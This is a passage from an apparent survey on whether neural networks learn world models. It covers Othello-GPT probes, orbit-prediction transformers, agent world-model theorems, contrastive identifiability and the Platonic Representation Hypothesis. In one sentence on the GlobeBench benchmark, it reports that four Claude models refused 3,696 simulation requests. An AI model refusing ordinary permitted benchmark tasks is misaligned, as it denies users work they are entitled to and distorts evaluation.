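Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% for compression and detected practically every difference between boards. The version trained on tournament games scored 0% and detected 27% of the differences. When the researchers replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, the tournament version completed a legal game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the other. Yet nonlinear probes had recovered over 90% of the squares from the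 tournament version's states, so probes can recover most of the board from a network that handles unfamiliar positions badly.

The Othello and taxi results therefore agree better than they first seem to. In both, the networks trained on random behaviour recovered much more of the process than those trained on purposeful behaviour. One reason may be coverage, since random behaviour reaches places that experts avoid, and the random datasets were also much larger. The objective may also matter, because a network must identify every legal move to predict random legal moves, but it can ignore legal moves that no expert would make if it only has to predict experts. These experiments don't separate the two explanations.

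### Planets without gravity

A network might recover a process well enough for its own task without being able to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained networks new tasks. They were inspired by the history of astronomy, in which Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits and Newton later found laws of motion and gravity that explained those shapes and also applied to other problems.

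They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which trains the network on a small amount of new data and examines how it fills in the rest. The probes described so far try to read the network's internal states instead.

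In Othello, for example, the researchers randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained the network on a few games with these labels, and repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network learns new tasks in terms of the board, it should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. Across many sets of labels, it should also often give different answers for games that lead to different boards. A network that always answers 1 would meet the first condition but fail the second.

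For orbits, the new targets were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. The network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different values of these quantities, and different predictions for orbits with similar values.

The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law is

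F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

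This comparison is partly unfair. The planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, Gm₂/r², so a light planet and a heavy one can follow practically the same orbit under very different forces. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, which could have revealed their masses. A network given only positions can't determine a mass that barely affects them, but the comparison model received the masses directly.

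Missing masses don't explain everything, though. A planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so a network that had learned the law could still work out how the force changes with distance. The missing masses also don't explain why the network gave different answers for orbits that were similar in every respect, including mass.

Kepler's work shows why accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law. Once a few observations have fixed the shape of an ellipse and the planet's speed along it, geometry is enough to predict the rest of the orbit. The training objective doesn't reward a description for also predicting forces.

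Vafa and colleagues found that training a transformer to predict the next move in Othello did not clearly help it learn new tasks in terms of the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started the new tasks from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues trained new networks for these tests rather than using Li and colleagues' originals.

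In a further experiment, the researchers trained one network to output the whole board. Even when it got squares wrong, the incorrect board often allowed exactly the right set of next moves. All the networks they tested also tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. These results suggest that the networks grouped positions by what mattered for predicting the next move.

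This is compatible with Othello-GPT having a readable board that it uses to choose its moves, because the inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the board when learning something new. A network training on a small dataset may learn a shortcut through other features even if its internal states contain the whole board.

The failure with orbits may also depend on the type of network. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the plain transformer's failure in the assumptions built into such networks.

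### Direct fit

The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and his colleagues have a more general explanation for results like these, which they call direct fit. On their view, brains and artificial networks have so many adjustable connections, and so much data, that they can handle new cases without needing to find the rules behind the data. They do this by interpolation, which means filling in the gaps between cases they have already seen.

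For example, a large network trained on thousands of points from a sine wave between −5 and 5 can predict new points in that range almost perfectly. Beyond 5, its predictions drift away from the wave, because it has fitted the points without learning the formula that generates them. Direct fit theorists say that this is often good enough, since a large and varied dataset leaves few new cases outside its range. They compare this kind of learning to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of them.

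The orbit network fits this account well. So do the shortest-route and tournament networks, which did well on familiar sequences but failed after a few unusual turns or moves. Direct fit also predicts the advantage of random training data, because broader data leave smaller gaps.

Othello-GPT is harder to explain this way. The twenty million games it was trained on are a tiny sample of the possible games. Two lists of moves that differ in one place can lead to boards with different legal moves, so averaging the answers for similar lists would often give the wrong moves. The network also gave the right moves for edited boards that no game can produce, none of which could have been in its training data.

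A defender of direct fit could reply that the network interpolates between boards instead of lists of moves, but it would first have to compute the board, and that computation recovers a large part of the process. Hasson and colleagues allow that structure can appear inside a network as a by-product of fitting. If a by-product can be as detailed as a board that the network uses to choose its moves, the claim that networks don't learn the structure behind their data becomes much weaker. Othello-GPT doesn't refute the narrower claim that networks work only within the range of their training data. It has no tokens for the extra squares of a 10-by-10 board, so we wouldn't expect it to play on one.

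### Must a capable agent have a model of its environment?

These experiments can only show what particular networks have learned. Two theorems state more generally that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained. They concern systems that choose actions, so they don't apply directly to networks that only predict.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone may have altered the world first, for example by forcing a switch on. The agent is told about the alteration but cannot retrain. They prove that if the agent still makes the best decision after every such alteration, an observer can work out from its decisions alone how the variables that affect the score cause one another.

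A lamp shows how the proof works. The lamp is on with an unknown probability p, and the agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether it is on. An experimenter announces that she will force the lamp on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp will then be on with probability

q + (1 − q)p

and the best agent will guess "on" as soon as this exceeds one half. If its guess changes when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

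The observer can repeat the procedure with a nearby switch forced on and then off. If p changes, the switch affects the lamp. With enough alterations, this procedure can reveal every probability and every causal link that matters to the score. Richens and Everitt prove that for agents that fall slightly short of the best score, the recovered model is approximate, and its error shrinks as the agent's score approaches the best.

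The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the parts of the world that determine its score, which rules out most of what people usually mean by acting. The best decision must depend on the state of the world, and the result fails for a few finely balanced environments. Conversely, anyone with a correct causal model can work out the best decisions.

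In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The theorem's world model is the full list of those probabilities.

The agent receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then find the engineer". Its chance of achieving any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

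√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| Longest goal, n | Failure rate, δ | True probability, P | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent that does only half as well as the best possible agent can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. But in the last row the maximum error is twice the probability itself, so an agent may satisfy the theorem without having any information about rare events.

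The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a machine produces a part with unknown probability each time someone pulls its lever. The agent must press a red button and then get at most k parts in 100 pulls, or press a blue button and then get more than k. A capable agent will choose whichever outcome is more likely. If it presses blue for values of k up to 29 and red from 30 upwards, the machine must produce a part on about 30% of pulls.

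The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at immediate goals and has no other abilities. Such an agent may have to rank two levers by how likely they are to work, but the ranking doesn't reveal how likely either one is.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

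### What "contain" means

In both theorems, an agent contains a model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's behaviour. A railway timetable contains the trains' average speeds in this sense, because anyone who knows the distances can work out the speeds, even though the timetable doesn't list them and the trains run without using them.

This is much weaker than finding a board inside Othello-GPT. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. It also doesn't locate the model in any internal state. The claim is stronger in another respect, because the model has to predict how the environment will change, while a probe for the Othello board only recovers the current position.

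Richens and colleagues see an advantage in working from behaviour. They warn that the usual test, editing a supposed world model and checking whether the agent responds appropriately, risks circular reasoning because it assumes the kind of adaptability that already requires a causal model. This problem seems less serious for Othello-GPT, since Li and colleagues measured whether its moves changed appropriately and could have found that they didn't.

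The theorems do improve on the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Under its assumptions, that theorem shows only that the controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing could meet this condition, although it would contain no information about the system. People nevertheless often take the theorem to mean that anything able to control a system must have a model of it.

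Critics can still argue that the new theorems assume most of what they conclude. Giving the agent an either-or goal is close to asking it directly about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that good answers reveal them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls the universally capable agent "generically unattainable" in an environment too large to learn completely. It proposes certifying an agent's model only for the parts of the environment where the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, since their proof uses only a small set of goals, but recovering each probability still depends on the agent's competence at goals that involve it.

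The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions, which matters because practical systems rarely see everything relevant.

How much of the process an agent must capture depends on what it can do. Suppose two gauges in a factory always change together. To achieve goals in the factory, an agent may need to predict both readings, but it doesn't need to know whether one gauge drives the other. It would need to know that to cope after someone disconnects one. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

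### Current language models

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the complete process behind ordinary text, so researchers have to use smaller worlds whose rules they know. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about how three people could be seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

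*GlobeBench* (2026) tested how well 18 general-purpose models newer than GPT-4, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could simulate environments in text without special training. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded on 21.75% of the 1,632 items, while the Digital World Model, which Patronus AI built specifically for such simulation, succeeded on 5.21%. Comparing all the models is difficult because four Claude models refused a total of 3,696 requests.

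*CivWorldBench* (2026) uses simulated worlds with several agents and includes questions about what would happen after an intervention. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol also receives a manual with the rules of the simulation and patterns found in 447 other worlds. Comparing its answers with and without the manual can help show whether it doesn't know the rules or has trouble applying them.

These benchmarks measure something different from the experiments on Othello-GPT. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that some think any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a model of the world. A language model may simulate an environment badly because it lacks information about the environment or because it fails to apply the information it has over many steps.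 It may also simulate an environment well by following rules given in the prompt, without having recovered them from its training data.

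## Does the objective determine which representation is learned?

Othello-GPT codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Another network could code the discs as black and white and make the same predictions. The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so both networks would have the same loss on every game.

### Rearranging a hidden layer

The simplest way to change a network's internal states without changing its output is to swap two hidden units along with their weights. Swapping the two in the rain network leaves the sum at the output the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all with the same loss, so the objective can't determine which unit responds to what.

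Linear units can also be mixtures of each other. Suppose one hidden unit holds a temperature score a, another holds a humidity score b, and the output is 3a + b. In a second network, the hidden units hold (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, which amounts to rotating the original state by 45 degrees. With output weights of 2.83 and −1.41, the second network always gives the same output as the first. For a = 2 and b = 1:

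| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| Rotated | 2.12 | −0.71 | 2.83 × 2.12 + 1.41 × 0.71 = 7 |

No unit in the rotated network responds to temperature alone, although a linear probe could recover the temperature from either network.

Unlike rotation, stretching changes the distances between hidden states. We can stretch a unit by multiplying its input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10, which leaves the network's output the same. Suppose three days have the hidden states (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first day is closest to the second. After we stretch the first unit, the second day's state is (10, 0), and the first day is closest to the third. So the loss alone doesn't even determine which inputs have similar hidden states.

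Other parts of the design can remove some of this freedom. ReLU applies a threshold to each unit separately, so rotating the units usually changes the output, though they can still be swapped or stretched without changing it. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is larger for some stretched versions than for others, but rotating a linear layer doesn't change it.

Networks with identical outputs can differ in what information their states carry, not just in the coordinates they use to represent it. Suppose we add two hidden units that both hold the day of the week, with output weights of 1 and −1. Their effects cancel, so the output stays the same, but a probe can now read the day of the week from the hidden layer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two experimental studies from 2025, by Smith and others and by Kumar and others, which found that networks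 can behave the same way even when their internal states don't match.

### Recovering hidden causes from pairs

Under some conditions, though, the objective determines much more. The hidden causes of the data are called identifiable if every network with the lowest possible loss recovers them, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

For example, a network might receive photographs of a clock with a single hand, where the hidden cause is the angle of the hand. Each photograph has a partner taken shortly before or after, when the hand was at a similar angle. Contrastive training makes the network's states for partners more similar and its states for unrelated photographs less similar.

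Suppose the probability of a partner whose angle differs by Δ is proportional to e^(κ cos Δ), where a larger κ means that partners are closer together. The network's states f and f′ for two photographs imply a probability proportional to e^(f·f′/τ), where f·f′ is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) and τ is a constant. With enough unrelated photographs, the loss becomes a cross-entropy between these two distributions. It is therefore lowest when they match, which requires

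f·f′ = τκ cos Δ

The states must then lie on a circle, separated by the same angles as the clock hands. The network can put 12 o'clock anywhere on the circle and run the hours in either direction, but it can't put 1 o'clock next to 7 o'clock without raising the loss.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues prove this for spheres of any dimension in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). They assume that all positions on the sphere are equally common, that partners spread out equally in every direction, and that different hidden causes always produce different observations. If the network is flexible enough and reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited supply of unrelated examples, it recovers the hidden causes up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

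A second version of the theorem covers causes that vary within a box or another convex region. If the similarity measure in the loss matches the way partners vary, the network recovers the causes up to stretching, rotation and shifting. For some kinds of variation, it recovers them up to swaps and sign flips alone, so each unit corresponds to a single cause.

The assumption about partners is hard to meet in practice. The theorem for spheres requires every cause to vary by a similar amount between partners, but when the partners are altered copies of one photograph, a dog's colours may vary a lot while its breed never does. The assumption about observations also fails whenever one object hides another, because the hidden object could be anything. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match their assumptions exactly, but report that their networks still recovered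 the causes approximately in simulations with severe mismatches.

### Recovering hidden causes from labels

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) extend this approach to ordinary classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that the examples in each class cluster around that class's centre on a sphere.

Suppose the hidden cause of each photograph is a point (z₁, z₂) on a circle, and three equally common classes have their centres at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If κ is 2, the correct log-odds between the classes, in natural logarithms, are:

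- first class against second: 3z₁ − 1.73z₂
- first class against third: 3z₁ + 1.73z₂

Adding the two gives 6z₁, and subtracting the first from the second gives 3.46z₂. Anyone who knows the correct class probabilities can therefore work out the hidden position. The network's log-odds are weighted sums of its last hidden layer, so if its probabilities are correct, a linear probe on that layer can recover the position too.

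The first two classes alone would give one equation for two unknowns, so the theorem requires more classes than hidden dimensions, with well-spread centres. It also assumes that the last hidden layer has as many units as there are hidden dimensions, a number that engineers don't usually know. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because the argument depends on the linear step from the last hidden layer to the output.

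The labels don't have to be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues first prove their result for a method that gives every training example its own label, and treat ordinary class labels as a special case. In both cases, the network has to separate examples according to their hidden causes to get the probabilities right.

They then tested the theorem on simulated data, where they knew the hidden causes. The score is the percentage of the variation in those causes that a linear function of the network's states could predict on new examples. All these tests used 100 classes:

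| Hidden dimensions | How examples spread around class centres | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | As the theorem assumes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | As the theorem assumes, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | As the theorem assumes, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | As the theorem assumes, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | Normal distribution | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace distribution | 85.4% |

The score hardly changes with the normal distribution, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but drops to 65.5% with tighter clusters, which satisfy them. The theorem describes networks with the lowest possible loss, and a network that comes close to that loss after ordinary training may still recover the hidden causes poorly.

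The results on images are harder to interpret. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify objects in artificial images, then used linear probes to recover other properties. In one dataset, the probe's estimates of object size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true sizes when it used raw pixels, and 0.99 when it used a trained convolutional network. In another, an object's horizontal position was already easy to read from the pixels (0.92), which left little room for improvement. The comparison was with raw pixels instead of untrained networks, so some of the improvement could come from the network's design rather than its training.

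Nobody has a complete list of the hidden causes of real photographs, so the researchers used properties that people had annotated, such as whether an image was unusually dark. They could usually decode these properties from trained networks better than chance, but they accept that the properties are probably not the true causes. They also point out that an object's orientation in three dimensions doesn't fit their assumptions, because the space of possible orientations isn't shaped like the kind of sphere they assume.

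These theorems leave some of the freedom we saw in the temperature network. A linear transformation can still mix temperature and humidity in every unit. The theorem for ordinary classification also allows stretching, so it doesn't determine which examples are closest together in the hidden layer. But it rules out arbitrary nonlinear rearrangements, which would make the hidden causes much harder to read.

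### The route to a solution

When several solutions have the same loss, which one a network learns depends on the optimization procedure. Suppose a linear network receives the inputs (2, 1) when the target is 1 and (−2, −1) when the target is −1. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 give zero loss.

Because the first input is twice as large, gradient descent changes w₁ twice as fast as w₂. If both start at zero, they end at 0.4 and 0.2. The first input then contributes 0.8 to the output and the second contributes 0.2, even though either input alone could have produced the full output. A network that starts with weights of 0 and 1 already has zero loss, so its weights never change.

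The difference becomes visible when the inputs disagree:

| Weights | Output for inputs 2 and 1 | Output for inputs 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two inputs always varied together in the training data, so all of these networks have the same loss. Gradient descent starting from zero produces a network that relies more on the larger input, just as the networks in the canary and salmon example learned stronger patterns first. Stopping training early can therefore prevent a network from learning a weaker pattern that it would have learned with more training.

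*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that deep networks generally favour simple solutions, and that larger networks do so more strongly. Penalties on large weights contribute to this preference, but the paper cites evidence that it exists even without such penalties. But what counts as simple depends on the network. The transformer trained on planetary orbits didn't find Newton's law of gravitation, even though the law is a short formula.

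### What the architecture contributes

A network's architecture also favours some solutions before training begins. In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) illustrates why this matters with a greyscale photograph of his cat. The photograph has 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible pictures of that size. No network could learn them one by one. Most of them look like random noise, though, because physical laws allow only a tiny proportion to arise from real scenes.

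Poldrack draws on a 2017 paper by Lin and others, which identifies several properties of the physical world that make learning easier. Nearby things affect each other most, the same laws apply in different places, and large objects consist of smaller parts. The design of convolutional networks matches these properties. Each unit in an early layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, the same weights apply to every patch, and later layers combine the results.

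Connecting every pixel in the cat photograph to an equally large hidden layer would take about 2.4 trillion weights. A filter that covers a three-by-three-pixel patch needs only nine, because it reuses them across the whole image. Reusing weights this way builds in the assumption that an edge in one corner looks much like an edge in another, which suits photographs but would make little sense for a spreadsheet whose columns could appear in any order.

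Reizinger and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same data with the same objective, so their experiments show the effect of the network's design. On the dataset where the convolutional network scored 0.99 for object size, a network without convolutions scored 0.89. The convolutional network usually did better, but there were exceptions, such as a dataset of simple shapes where it scored 0.92 for size and the other network scored 0.98.

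Poldrack goes further and argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because it couldn't memorise every possible situation. This is a good argument that a successful network must exploit some of that structure, but it doesn't establish how much or which parts. For example, the network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan could find routes between new pairs of places despite having a poor internal map.

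### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained in different ways, even on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". We might instead expect different networks to have very different internal states if the loss, the data, the optimizer and the architecture all affect them. They name the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality that lies behind appearances.

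They give three reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable solutions than a network that does only one. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution. And if networks favour simple solutions, they should tend to arrive at the same ones.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar internal states in the vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. The score is the average proportion of matches. It depends only on similarities within each model, so swapping units or rotating the states doesn't change it.

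Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures, for which chance would give a score of about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

They also compared 78 vision models, and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar internal states.

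### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence would follow mathematically. This world consists of a series of separate events. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations made close together in time from random pairs. At the lowest loss, the inner product of the states for two events a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

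log [P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that the events occur close together. Suppose lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.01, and the probability of both together is 0.005. If they were unrelated, that probability would be 0.0001, so they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

Suppose one network sees pictures of events and another reads words for them. If each event always produces one particular picture and one particular word, and no other event produces either, then any two pictures co-occur with the same probability as the two corresponding words. The inner products in the two networks then differ only by a constant, so the distances between states are identical. One network's layout is a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other's.

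The researchers tested the idea on colours. They built one layout from how often colours appear near each other in photographs and others from language models trained on text. Both kinds roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colours.

The one-to-one assumption is the argument's main weakness, because many pictures fit the caption "a dog on a beach" and one picture can have many captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how similar the networks can become. In a preliminary test, longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

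Even without this problem, the theorem would show only that the network learns a model of which events occur together. Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so it does not indicate whether lightning causes thunder or thunder causes lightning.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity between the networks. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among inputs in two networks, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

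Suppose two networks' states consist of independent random numbers, d per input, for the same n inputs. Their raw CKA score will be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the score is about 0.11 when d is 128, 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. Wider networks can therefore look much more alike by chance.

Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. With more pairs, the best score tends to be higher by chance alone.

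Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then rescaled each raw score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if it fell below the threshold. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4.

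They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in similarity as model size increased. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If two networks agreed on every distance, they would also agree on every neighbour, but agreement on neighbours doesn't imply agreement on distances.

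### Close neighbours in a larger crowd

Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is very detailed. In a set of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may be one of only a few that show vehicles, so the others will be its nearest neighbours in both models. With millions of pictures, its nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model may be captions about the same make of car.

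The researchers tested this by searching for neighbours among more pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the proportion of matches among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but only about one match for every 12 pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger collections, so adding examples doesn't destroy agreement in general.

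When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of examples, agreement between text and images stayed stable. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the original collection. They therefore argue that both the original result and the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction reflect broad categories.

Longer captions raise the agreement between language and vision models only up to a point, which limits how far a defender of the Platonic hypothesis can blame captions for leaving out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words per picture, and agreement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, it reached only 51–58% of the level between different vision models.

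They also tested whether better language models still agree more closely with vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models didn't continue the trend Huh and colleagues found, although it partly continued on two measures closer to next-token prediction. The vision models were fixed, so this result doesn't rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve together.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. One likely reason is that random weights roughly preserve similarities already present in the text, so untrained networks of similar design end up with similar states. Training then changes those states differently in each model. High similarity between two trained models is weak evidence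 of a shared model of reality unless it exceeds what their design and inputs alone would produce.

### Agreement about what?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) regards the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Landau and Keren argue that measuring similarity can't settle this. A similarity score compares the relations among one network's states with the relations among another's. It doesn't determine whether a state is about a dog, the light reflected from a dog or anything at all. (Philosophers discuss a version of this difficulty as the disjunction problem.)

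For example, if we trained one network on the English family tree and another on the Italian one, they could develop identical patterns of similarity even though they had learned about different people. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two networks trained on the same mislabelled mushrooms could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Huh and colleagues could reply that the real world has a much richer structure than a family tree, so two networks are unlikely to match in detail unless they have learned about the same things. This makes convergence better evidence of a common source. But that source could still be a shared set of statistical patterns, and Landau and Keren accept that networks may converge on those. They argue that to show the networks' states are about reality, researchers would also have to explain what determines their content and what the rest of the network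 uses them for.

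## When does a learned state represent something, and not merely correlate with it?

Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs, and most of the wolves in its training photographs are standing in snow. One of its hidden units pushes the output towards "wolf" whenever it is active. The unit might represent wolves, snow, or anything that is either. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1980s, mostly using the example of frogs snapping at flies, and their theories disagree about what gives such a state its content.

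### Wolves, snow or either

The network has 200 training photographs:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 90 | 10 |
| Dog | 10 | 90 |

The unit is active for the 110 photographs that contain a wolf, snow or both. Training could easily produce such a unit, because gradient descent tends to put some weight on every input that varies with the target.

Now someone shows the network a husky in snow. The hidden unit becomes active and the network outputs "wolf". The output is wrong because the engineers decided what it would stand for, but nobody decided that for the hidden unit. If the unit represents wolves, it is wrong about the husky. If it represents snow, or "wolf or snow", it is right and the mistake happens later in the network.

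Correlation doesn't determine whether the unit represents wolves or snow. Of the 110 photographs that activate the unit, 100 contain a wolf and 100 contain snow, so its activity carries 0.76 bits of information about each. It carries more, 0.99 bits, about whether the photograph contains at least one of the two. If the unit represented whatever it correlated with best, it would represent "wolf or snow", and it would never have been wrong in training.

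Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's word for an either-or statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces it with a crude theory on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the "cat" state, so the theory implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person made no mistake. The cause of any apparent error becomes part of the content in the same way. The problem also arises without errors. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, the resulting thought is about a cat, though talk of a dog caused it.

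The unit could also represent something closer to the network. The network's input is a list of pixel values, so the unit also correlates with pale pixels and with certain outlines of ears. A person who sees a chair across the room tries to sit on the chair, not on the light reflected from it. Human vision therefore evidently represents things beyond the signals it receives from them, and a theory of content has to explain how.

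### Content from the past

Teleosemantics approaches the problem through functions. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating wolves even when no wolf is present. The state can then be wrong, provided that something in its history picks out wolves.

In Fred Dretske's 1988 theory, that history is one of learning. Some internal states already indicate things in the environment. When learning connects one of these states to a behaviour because of what the state indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of a behaviour from its structuring cause. In the wolf network, the triggering cause is the photograph that activates the unit, and the structuring cause is the training that connected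 the unit to the output "wolf".

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske faces a dilemma in saying what training recruited the unit to indicate. In Dretske's strict sense, a state indicates something only if that thing is certain to be present whenever the state occurs, at least in the local conditions. In the training photographs, the unit strictly indicates "wolf or snow" and neither one alone. Its response to the husky in the snow is therefore not a mistake, and it can go wrong only in new surroundings, for example if white sand activates it. Buckner objects that real learners make plenty of mistakes while they are still learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, the unit indicates wolves and snow equally well, and Dretske needs another way to choose between them.

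The training labels give a reason to think that a unit responding to both wolves and snow represents wolves. The unit's push towards the label "wolf" raised the loss when the image showed a dog in snow, and lowered it when the image showed a wolf without snow. So training connected the unit to "wolf" because of the wolves, and responding to snow helped only when a wolf was also present. A critic can reply that training also kept the unit's response to snow, because snow was a good sign of a wolf.

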